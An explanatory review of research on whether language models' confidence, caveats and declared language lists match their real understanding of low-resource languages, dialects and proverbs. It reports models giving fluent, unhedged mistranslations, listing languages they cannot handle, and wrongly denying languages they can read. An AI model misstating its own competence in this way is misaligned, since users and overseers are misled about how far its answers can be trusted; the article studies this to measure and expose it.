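# Do language models know how well they understand low-resource languages and culturally embedded text?

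## What it means for a model to claim that it understands a text

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and uses those predictions to answer questions, translate and summarise. Most of that text is in a few languages. The model will still answer in, or about, many others, and its answers tend to read smoothly whether or not it has understood the text it was given. So for any given language, we need to ask both how much the model understands and whether its own signals match that understanding.

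A model can translate a sentence fluently while getting its meaning wrong. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, translate sentences related to the COVID-19 pandemic from Nigerian Fulfulde into English. One sentence means "Several measures are commonly used to quantify mortality." The model produced "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." The English is grammatical and carries no sign of doubt, so a health worker who reads no Fulfulde would mistake a remark about statistics for an accusation of fraud. In several other sentences, the model translated "fever" as "frog", an error the same health worker would probably catch.

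Fluency is how well a translation reads, and adequacy is how much of the source's meaning it keeps. The death-toll sentence is fluent but badly inadequate. It counts as a claim to understand Fulfulde because of what it leads readers to expect, and they may act on it. This doesn't require the model to hold beliefs about itself.

### Four kinds of signal

The coarsest signal is a yes or no about a whole language, as when a user asks whether the model supports Wolof. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) calls this "declared support" and compares it with behaviour, such as naming the language of a sentence or translating it. The answer has to be checked against behaviour because the companies behind these models publish no complete list of supported languages. The same paper points out that language support is more than one property. A model may recognise Wolof but be unable to translate it, so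 a yes alone doesn't show which abilities the model is claiming.

A model can state its confidence in a single answer as a number ("80%") or a phrase ("I think"). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also describes implicit markers, such as background detail or a mention of someone's expertise, which can make an answer sound sure without any words about certainty. Researchers have to convert phrases into numbers before comparing them with the model's accuracy. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its conversion from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". A hedge in Hausa may not correspond to the same number as its nearest English equivalent, so the conversion can add error in the low-resource languages that matter most here.

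Output probability does not appear in the text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In a multiple-choice test, researchers can treat the probability of the chosen label, A to D, as the model's confidence, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond the Final Layer*. Free text is harder because many wordings can express the same answer, and the probability of a particular wording is not the probability that its meaning is right. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares such counts with output probabilities, written percentages and hedges. Many companies now offer their models only through an interface that restricts access to the internals, as Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025)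 note in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, so ordinary users may have only the model's written answer to judge by.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two accounts of how a model produces a written confidence score. On the "first-order" account, the model reports its internal confidence. On the "second-order" account, it evaluates its answer separately, using partly independent information. If the first-order account were right, the written score and the internal confidence would be equally reliable, but earlier studies had found a difference between them. Evidence that one is reliable is therefore only weak evidence that the other is.

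The last signal, a plain answer without any caveat, is the one in the Fulfulde case. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured helpfulness and decisiveness and rarely hedged, so plain answers are common. It is debatable whether leaving out a caveat amounts to claiming understanding. Some researchers score it as a claim. The grading instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tell a judging model to rate an unhedged sentence, or a short and decisive answer, towards 100 on a confidence scale of 0 to 100. But test instructions often leave no room to express doubt. In *WISDOM*, a large collection of proverbs, Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) told models to explain each proverb in exactly one sentence with no filler, so a model that obeyed could hardly add that it was guessing. A missing caveat is therefore better evidence of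 overclaiming (signalling more understanding than the model shows when tested) in an open conversation than in a benchmark.

All four signals come from the model that gives the answer. Quality estimation, which predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human translation, often relies on a separate program instead.

### What there is to understand

A claim to understand a text can be true at one level and false at another. The relevant levels are which language it is, the topic, the literal sense, and the figurative or social meaning. In the Fulfulde case, the model's sentence is about counting deaths, so it got the topic right but the literal sense wrong.

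Models can fail even at the first level. When Bansal and colleagues asked for translations from English into Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced Sorani Kurdish instead. At higher levels, a model may recognize a single name and base its interpretation on that. Gemini turned a Kanuri sentence about compulsory face masks in Panama into one about the Panama Papers and hidden wealth. A check for whether the output "mentions Panama" would have passed it.

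In ordinary tests too, a model can score higher on naming a text's topic than on answering questions about its content. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested small models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Qwen3-1.7B named the topic of a text correctly 75% of the time, averaged over the four languages, and answered 49% of reading-comprehension questions correctly. The two tests use different formats and texts, so the 26-point gap doesn't cleanly measure the difference between the two skills. But a researcher asking whether the model understands Urdu could get a fairly encouraging answer or a poor one, depending on which test they chose.

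Failures to understand figurative language are harder to spot, because a model's literal reading can be flawless. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) had GPT-4.1 write stories around Persian proverbs. One proverb, which translates as "What you read from the page, I know by heart", contrasts surface knowledge with real mastery, but the model wrote about a child who memorises a school poem. Another, literally "With a new sleeve, eat the rice", is a cynical remark that people honour good clothes over inner worth. GPT-4.1's story ended with the opposite lesson, that character matters more than clothes. These examples show that a model can translate every word of a proverb and still reverse its point, but they are selected failures, so they don't measure how often the model goes wrong.

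People also use idioms literally (a person can kick an actual bucket), so the figurative level of reading is not always the better one. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tests both readings separately, in 18 languages and varieties. Models that leaned towards figurative readings when they saw an idiom without context also tended to score higher on figurative uses. Mixtral, which had almost no lean either way, scored best on literal uses. A high figurative score may therefore partly reflect a default towards figurative readings rather than a reading of the particular sentence.

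Understanding a phrase's social meaning also involves knowing how it affects the person who receives it. *CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,001 Chinese internet buzzwords, including "4000+", a coded curse. GPT-5.5 explained the curse correctly in one task but chose the literal option in another. Neither response alone probably shows what the model understands, which is a reason not to infer competence or confidence from a single prompt.

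When a model answers "yes", "80%" or simply gives a plain answer, it usually doesn't specify its level of understanding. This has led to interest in partial-understanding reports, which list what the model understood, what it guessed and what it could not read.

### Low-resource languages, dialects and culturally embedded text

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Labelled data consists of examples that people have annotated with an answer, such as a sentence paired with its translation. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) classified languages by these resources, and researchers still use their classification. They measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues,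 and found that languages fall into six groups.

| Class | Their name for it | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
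| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 holds 88% of the languages and has almost no unlabelled text. Class 1 has some text but almost no labelled data, and class 2 has a small set of labelled datasets. Class 3 has a strong presence on the web but too little labelled data. Class 4 has a lot of text but somewhat less labelled data than class 5, which has plenty of both. The number of speakers explains little of this difference. The paper opens with two national languages of about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. One has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogue entries, while the other has 5,500 articles and 2 entries.

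The classes are now a rough guide. They date from 2020, they count datasets regardless of size, and Wikipedia is only a stand-in for a current model's training data. Researchers often lack anything better. Zhou and colleagues estimated resource levels from each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, because the maker of LLaMA3 does not release the model's exact training data. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) sorts 6,420 languages by speaker population and by vitality, from institutional use to extinction. This separates a small language in decline from a large and healthy one that people seldom write online.

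A dialect of a large language can also be low-resource, because most written text may be in the standard variety while speakers use the dialect at home and spell it as they like. In *WISDOM*, native speakers rated seven models' explanations of Arabic proverbs, including those by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale from 0 (unusable) to 1 (flawless). The average was 0.63 for Modern Standard Arabic, 0.27 for Emirati Arabic and 0.22 for Mauritanian Arabic. Egyptian Arabic scored 0.65, perhaps because so much film and online writing uses it. Each average covers only about ten proverbs, and Chafik and colleagues used different proverbs for each variety, so small differences mean nothing. The drop from 0.63 to 0.22 is large enough to take seriously. So is the gap between Egyptian Arabic and the other two dialects, which shows that being a dialect does not by itself predict failure.

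Culturally embedded text is text whose meaning depends on practices, values or shared references that the words do not spell out. The standard example is a proverb, which a reader understands only by knowing when and why a native speaker would say it. Plain instructions can be culturally embedded too. *ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi et al., 2025) collects traditional recipes in ten endangered languages of eastern India. Without background information, Gemini 2.5 Flash turned a star fruit and fish curry into a dish of bamboo shoot and fish, and replaced the mortar and pestle with a cutting board and a gas stove.

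Scarce language resources and cultural embedding are separate problems. The Fulfulde sentence about mortality statistics would mean the same in any country, and it was difficult because of the language. Chinese buzzwords come from a language with an enormous amount of text, but they are difficult because their meaning depends on the community that coined them. A Mauritanian proverb presents both problems, and a reader cannot tell from a wrong explanation which one caused the error.

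### Measuring whether confidence matches understanding

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Confidence here means the probability of being right that a model gives its answer, whether researchers read it from the output probabilities or from the words. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $\alpha$,

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = \alpha) = \alpha .$$

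Of all the answers it gives at 80%, then, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The researcher sorts the answers into $B$ groups of similar confidence (Zhou and colleagues use ten), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with weights for group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr| .$$

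Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total.

Take an invented model that answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 36 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 20 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 60%, a gap of 0.30. In the second it is 50%, a gap of 0.10. So

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.22 .$$

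The model overclaims in both groups. If it instead underclaimed by the same amounts (signalling less understanding than it shows when tested), ECE would still be 0.22, because the formula discards the sign of each gap. ECE alone therefore does not distinguish overclaiming from underclaiming.

Suppose a second model gets the same 56 questions right and reports 56% confidence in every answer. All its answers fall into one group, where accuracy equals confidence, so its ECE is zero. But its confidence scores don't help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

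Two other measures help to expose this. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

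$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}) .$$

A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The measures for the two invented models are as follows.

| Measure | 90% and 60% confidence | 56% on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 56% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0 |
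| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.302 | 0.246 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 55% | 50% |

The uninformative model also has the better Brier score. That score combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the first model's overclaiming hurts its score more than its slight ability to separate them helps. The first model does better only on AUROC, and not by much. AUROC can also be insensitive to calibration, as Abbasli and colleagues mention. For example, halving every confidence that a model gives keeps its answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same however inaccurate the confidences become.

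Real results can resemble the invented ones. Zhou and colleagues tested LLaMA3 on human translations of the same multiple-choice exam. Its ECE was better in Yoruba (8.2%) than in French (13.9%), but its AUROC was worse (58% in Yoruba and 71% in French). The ECE was low in Yoruba because the model's confidence was low along with its accuracy. It got 27% of the Yoruba questions right, little better than picking one of the four options at random, and an ECE of 8.2% means that its confidence averaged no more than about 36%. Over the whole exam, that low confidence is a fairly accurate signal of the model's weak Yoruba, but the AUROC of 58% makes it nearly useless for deciding which individual answers to keep.

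### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Studies do not always treat it as a separate signal. Bansal and colleagues judged whether a model supports a language by how rarely it failed to translate. They counted as failures blank output, text in the wrong language, endless repetition and statements that the model could not do the task. All four leave an aid worker without a translation, but only the last signals the model's limits. By this count, GPT-5.4-mini supported all 36 languages tested, in both directions, including Dinka. Yet its translations from Dinka into English scored 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything under 10 is "almost useless".

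An application can also abstain for the model by accepting only answers whose confidence is above a threshold. The share of answers it accepts is its coverage. With a threshold of 80%, the first invented model has a coverage of 60%, and 60% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 56% when there is no threshold. To gain those four percentage points, the application rejects 40 of the 100 answers, including 20 correct ones. For the model that gives every answer a confidence of 56%, any threshold accepts all the answers or none.

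Using a single confidence threshold for several languages is also a problem because the same score may not mean the same thing in each. Hossen and colleagues simulated a system in which a small model passes a question to a larger one when its confidence is low. They measured confidence as the gap in probability between the small model's first and second choices. With one threshold for English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, the share of questions that reached the larger model differed between languages by as much as 30 percentage points. Giving each language the same quota removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy. But on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying the errors that the larger model would have corrected, because the small models were often highly confident and wrong.

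## Asking models which languages they know

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows Welsh is to ask it. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, May 2026) put questions of this kind to five models and compared their answers with what they then did. The models were Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.5 397B, which are openly released, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are closed.

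### One request in twenty wordings

The researchers wrote 20 English prompts asking models to list the languages they support, with their ISO codes (standard abbreviations, such as "cy" for Welsh). Some prompts were plain questions, and one asked for the list "for procurement", as a company choosing a supplier might. No model refused any of them. Each model then had to write a sentence in every language it listed. GlotLID, a separate program that recognises languages, checked whether each sentence was in the language claimed.

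The table shows how many languages each model listed for at least one wording and how many it listed for all 20, before and after this check.

| Model | Listed at least once | Listed all 20 times | Confirmed at least once | Confirmed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 28 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 38 | 140 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 1 | 134 | 1 |
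| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 7 | 35 | 7 |

Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages depending on how the question was worded, and English was the only one on every list. Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent, but only 38 of the 187 languages it listed appeared every time. A model's abilities don't change with the wording, so the variation comes from how the model responds to the wording, or from chance.

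"Support" is also a vague word. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists ten languages under the heading "Supported Languages", which refers to the menus of the company's apps. According to the same page, users can chat with Claude "in any language". Ten, 187 and "any" are all defensible answers, depending on what the question means. The request for ISO codes may also have affected the answers. The two-letter ISO standard covers a little over 180 languages, and three models from different companies reached 183 or 187. They may have been reproducing the standard's list, which would explain the similar totals, but this is a guess.

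The number of languages a model lists under all 20 wordings is a fragile measure, because one short or broken list can greatly reduce it. When the researchers ran the same test on smaller models, no language appeared on all 20 lists for Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen 2.5 3B, because at least one wording had produced a refusal, no readable list or a very different one. The share of the 20 lists on which each language appears would be a better measure of stability.

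### What the language check can establish

GlotLID's check removed 53 of GPT-5.4's 187 languages and 49 of Llama's 183. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the raw lists are too optimistic, and some of them surely are. But GlotLID also makes mistakes. When the researchers ran it on text samples in 201 known languages, it gave the exact code 81.4% of the time and reached no decision on another 9.1%. Even a person who wrote all 187 languages perfectly might therefore have had some removed. Models got another chance each time they listed a language, so GlotLID is less likely to have wrongly removed the languages they listed often.

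Some rejections may be differences of labelling, where GlotLID's label is a dialect and the list has the whole language. Albanian could be an example. It is missing from Claude's and Qwen's confirmed lists, yet both models correctly translated the Albanian for "I love you". The researchers present this as the models leaving Albanian out of their claims, but the models may have named it and then had their sentences fail the check.

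The opposite error, where a language is "confirmed" but the model doesn't understand it, matters more for judging understanding. GlotLID shows that a sentence looks like Welsh, but not that it makes sense or that the model could follow a Welsh speaker. One memorised phrase would pass.

### Yes-or-no answers

The researchers next asked each model about the languages on its own confirmed list, using questions such as "Can you write or speak Welsh?" and allowing only yes or no as an answer. In a separate test, the model had to read a short text and return its language code.

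| Model | Languages on its confirmed list | Answered yes | Named the language correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 134 | 99.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 140 | 88.9% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17 | 95.6% | 73.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 134 | 64.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 35 | 70.0% | 55.7% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that models claim languages whose texts they can't reliably identify. For GPT-5.4, the gap is 41 percentage points. The prompt may have contributed to this gap, because it asked for a two-letter ISO 639-1 code, which many languages don't have. Asturian, a language of northern Spain, has only the three-letter code "ast". Gemini returned "ast" and got credit for it, but a model that followed the instruction exactly might have given the code for Spanish. Gemini also failed on about a quarter of the texts from a list of just 17 languages that it had named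 itself, a failure rate high enough to raise suspicion about the scoring.

The "yes" column can reveal underclaiming but not overclaiming, because every language in it had passed the check and yes was always the right answer. A model that answers yes to everything would score 100%, so GPT-5.4's 99.5% could reflect good self-knowledge or just a tendency to answer yes. Distinguishing the two would have required asking about languages the model can't write, or invented ones. Some models did underclaim. Llama answered no for 36% of the languages in which it had written a passing sentence, and Qwen for 30%.

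### Attempting almost everything

The models were then asked to work in 203 languages, writing short stories, holding conversations with a language learner, translating to and from English, and writing Python code from a description. The story and translation prompts told the model to reply "unable to perform this task" if it couldn't do what they asked. Models seldom gave that reply, and across these tasks they typically attempted more than 94% of requests, often more than 98%. In the stories and conversations, only the two openly released models, Llama and Qwen, refused with any regularity.

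The quality of the work was much lower. The researchers scored translations with chrF++, which rates their character and word overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 did best, scoring 35 from English and 45 into English. The other four models scored between 24 and 31 in both directions. GPT-5.4's code was valid Python 99% of the time but passed the benchmark's tests only 76% of the time. Claude had the highest pass rate, at 86%.

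A chrF++ score can't be converted into a share of acceptable translations, so we can't use these figures to work out how often a model should have declined. They do show that a model's willingness to attempt a translation is a poor guide to how good the translation will be. The study proposes that models refuse languages they can't reliably support, which would have its own drawbacks.

A translation model, NLLB-200, produced the non-English prompts, so a model that looks incompetent in a language may have been given bad instructions. An automatic quality score for the prompts averaged 0.49 for class 0 languages, which have almost no digital text, and 0.82 for class 4. One published "Acehnese" prompt gives its instructions in Indonesian, and only the sentence to translate is in Acehnese. Within the two lowest classes, prompt quality correlated only weakly with success (between 0.03 and 0.34,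 depending on the task). The researchers infer that bad prompts add noise but don't explain the whole gap between languages. That seems right, though the correlations would also be weak if the automatic score were unreliable in these languages.

Gemini showed the most striking mismatch between claims and behaviour. It named only 18 languages across all 20 wordings of the question, the fewest of any model. Yet when the researchers asked for longer texts in 141 languages, Gemini stayed in the requested language 89% of the time for class 0 languages, more than any other model. Llama, which had named 183 languages, did so 70% of the time. These percentages don't measure how well the models wrote in each language.

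Mukherjee and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports language support to separate three kinds of support. Declared support is the set of languages a model lists as supported. Stable support is the part of that list that stays the same however the question is worded, and task-conditional support is what the model can do in a particular task. Llama had very wide declared support and almost no stable support. Gemini listed few languages, but half of them were stable, and it could stay in the requested language for far more languages than it listed.

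### Saying no to Welsh

When the researchers asked Llama 4 Maverick whether it could write or speak Welsh, it answered no, but it correctly translated "Wyt ti'n byw yma?" as "Do you live here?" Qwen 3.5 answered no for Asturian, then correctly translated "El fueu siempre ye peligrosu" as "Fire is always dangerous". This kind of error gets less attention than overclaiming, but a Welsh speaker who believed the answer would give up on a tool that might have helped.

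The two cases are not quite contradictions, because the question was about writing and speaking, while the task was reading. Asturian is so close to Spanish that a Spanish speaker who had never studied it could translate that sentence and still be right to say that they can't write Asturian. The researchers make much the same point when they discuss whether a model that is good at Spanish and Portuguese should count as supporting Asturian or Mirandese. Welsh has no widely written relative that would help with translation in this way, so Llama's denial is the more convincing case of underclaiming, although four common words make a small test.

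Some of the study's other examples are weaker. Qwen answered no for Banjar, a language of Borneo, and then translated a sentence presented as Banjar that is ordinary Indonesian. GPT-5.4 supposedly denied knowing Tagalog, but it had been asked "Can you write or speak Q34057?", with a database code in place of the language's name. The rates in the yes-or-no test are better evidence of underclaiming than any of these selected cases.

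### Can a model consult its own knowledge of language?

When a model is asked whether it knows Welsh, its answer could draw on some internal trace of how well it handles the language, which would be introspection. Or the answer could be an inference that any outsider could make from the general knowledge that chatbots tend to be good at French and bad at languages with few speakers online.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for introspection about grammar, where they could measure the internal side directly. Take a grammatical sentence $S_1$ and an ungrammatical near-copy $S_2$. The probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences give one measure of its preference:

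$$\Delta\mathrm{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

Asking the model which sentence is better gives another measure, $\Delta\mathrm{Meta}$, computed the same way from the probabilities of its two possible answers. If the model draws on its own grammatical knowledge when it answers, $\Delta\mathrm{Meta}$ should correlate with $\Delta\mathrm{Direct}$.

That alone would prove little, because any two competent models will tend to agree about grammar. So Song and colleagues compared each model with others, including near-twins, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. A model $A$ that introspects should give answers that predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of its twin $B$:

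$$\mathrm{corr}(\Delta\mathrm{Meta}_A, \Delta\mathrm{Direct}_A) > \mathrm{corr}(\Delta\mathrm{Meta}_A, \Delta\mathrm{Direct}_B).$$

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed most, and found no such advantage. The models were accurate by both measures, so they had understood the question, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The result was the same when the models chose the likelier next word, in both ordinary text and nonsense. The grammar items were in English, which models know best. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result and that larger, closed models might behave differently.

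Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, questions what the gap between models' probabilities and their answers to direct questions means. The test sentences differed only in emphasis. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. In small models, probabilities identified the right sentence more often than direct questions did. In Gemma 4 31B, direct questions did better, and the better of two forced-choice prompts reached 95% accuracy, far above the probabilities. Pasternak then marked the emphasis with random symbols, which a model would hardly ever write by itself. Accuracy fell for both measures, but more for probabilities than for forced-choice questions.

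On this account, probabilities measure what a model would write, while questions measure how well it understands text it is given. The two can differ without either being the "true" measure of its competence. Pasternak suggests non-standard dialects as a further test. These could matter a good deal, because a model may understand a dialect that it almost never writes, and its probabilities would then understate what it knows. Pasternak also stresses that the case against introspection rests on null results.

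Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan proposed a light definition, under which a model introspects if it reports an internal state accurately and that state helped to cause the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition would count a patient who learns of a fever from a thermometer as introspecting. They require the process behind a self-report to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same computation or less. They tested whether models could report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. The models also judged their own temperature no better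 than other models did.

Models' claims about which languages they know could work the same way. If these claims depend on general knowledge and on hints in the question, a model's list of languages should change with the wording, as Llama's did. But none of these experiments asked about language support, so the connection is only plausible.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of more favourable results. In the first, models had learned to predict labels that experimenters computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the models could have done this without introspection. In the second, models detected when experimenters altered their internal activity, but the models tested in the paper often also reported an alteration when only the prompt was odd. Some positive evidence is harder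 to dismiss. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed.

A self-report can be useful without being introspective. A developer could train a model to repeat its measured scores for each language, and its answers would then be as good as the measurements. But most of the world's languages have no suitable test, and real introspection would be most useful for those languages.

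### What developers and outside testers publish

Google's *Available languages*, an early page of Gemini documentation, listed 38 supported languages, of which Swahili was the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. A list like this shows which languages the company means to support, but not how well the model handles Swahili compared with English.

Scores by language are more informative. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports several Claude models' scores in a set of languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The scores range from 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba and from 94.0% to 99.2% in Swahili. An earlier version of the page put Yoruba between 52.7% and 80.3%, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that professional translators had put into 14 languages. A Yoruba speaker can learn from such a table that the choice of model matters and that older figures are out of date, but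 it has no scores for the other 170 or so languages that Claude Opus 4.6 listed.

Outside testers fill some of the gap. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) publishes scores by language for models from many companies. People who tried it liked its attention to non-European languages but pointed out that academic benchmarks don't necessarily predict how an application will perform.

Exams written for human learners are a harder test than language identification. In *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, Lothritz and Cabot (2025) gave 45 models official Luxembourgish exams, from beginner level (A1) to full proficiency (C2). They chose the models partly on general descriptions such as "Supports German" or "Massively Multilingual Model", but models with the same description scored very differently. Among the massively multilingual ones, Claude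 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% at A1 and 69% at C2, while LeChat scored 42% and 32%. Claude answered 89% of all vocabulary questions correctly, but only 43% of the 21 on idioms and metaphors.

Exam scores can also be misleading. Several mid-sized models scored close to zero on these multiple-choice questions, worse than random guessing, yet many of them did well at writing Luxembourgish headlines and short descriptions. They probably didn't give their answers in the required form, but the score doesn't show whether a model did badly for that reason or because it didn't know the language.

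## Confidence on the same questions asked in many languages

In a parallel design, researchers ask a model the same questions in many languages. This avoids comparing scores on different exams, such as one in Luxembourgish and one in Swahili, when one exam may be harder. Because the correct answers stay the same, a change in accuracy has to come from the language or the translation, and researchers can check whether the model's confidence changes too. If a model's accuracy and average confidence are both 20 points lower in Swahili than in English, its confidence roughly reflects its weaker Swahili, at least on average. If its confidence barely drops, the model overstates how well it can answer in Swahili.

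Studies often use two tests that have the same questions in every language. MMMLU mostly tests knowledge of school and professional subjects, and human translators put it into 14 languages. Belebele has questions about short passages in 122 languages and varieties, so it mostly tests reading comprehension.

These measurements date back to at least 2022, and the early ones used models that are now obsolete. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, trained mBERT and XLM-R on English examples and tested them in other languages. When XLM-R judged whether one sentence followed from another, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. The error tended to be larger for languages with less training text and for those whose grammar is less like English. Krause,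 Tufa and colleagues (2023), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that GPT-3.5 expressed too much confidence in every language tested, while its accuracy dropped in the lower-resource ones. *MlingConf* (2025), first posted in 2024, separated general questions from questions about a language's own society and geography. Confidence was most reliable in English for the general questions and in the local language for the local ones.

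### Eight model families in over 100 languages

Zhou and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, testing eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMMLU and Belebele. Each prompt included eight worked examples in the language of the question. The table shows their results on MMMLU (an AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing).

| Model family | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
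|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80.4% | 64.1% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 73.8% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 71.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 64.7% | 56.4% |

All eight families were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones outside English, by 6 to 16 points. Seven also had a higher ECE outside English. The exception, Olmo3, was badly calibrated in English too. LLaMA3 had the widest ECE gap, largely because it was so well calibrated in English. Mistral had a smaller gap, but its confidence outside English was less accurate than LLaMA3's, so the "other languages" columns are a better guide than the gap for choosing a model for Swahili.

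Model size did not improve calibration in the one case Zhou and colleagues checked. LLaMA-3.1-70B, several times larger than the LLaMA3 model in the table, had an ECE of 23.5% on MMMLU. Training on more languages may help. Qwen3, trained on text in 119 languages, has an ECE gap of 1.6 points between English and other languages, compared with 5.5 points for Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29. Zhou and colleagues credit the wider language coverage, but Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

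### Underclaiming, overclaiming and the role of resources

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Zhou and colleagues also looked at the distribution of confidence scores. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English but underconfident in other languages. Aya, which was designed to be multilingual from the start, was overconfident in every language, including English. Zhou and colleagues connect this difference to training priorities. LLaMA3's developers did most of their later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely, in English, while Aya's developers prioritized language coverage and paid less attention to calibration. With just one model of each kind, this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

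LLaMA3's underconfidence outside English is also only an average. In Chinese, it answered 23% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 42%. Reporting zero confidence in every answer would have produced an error of only 23 points, so it must have overclaimed a good deal. Raising its confidence scores in every language other than English to correct for the average would make the Chinese scores worse.

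On Belebele, which covers many more languages, LLaMA3's confidence tended to be more reliable in languages with a larger share of web pages. Its AUROC rose with that share (a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match in order), and its Brier score, where lower is better, fell (−0.59). These correlations are strong for such a rough measure of resources.

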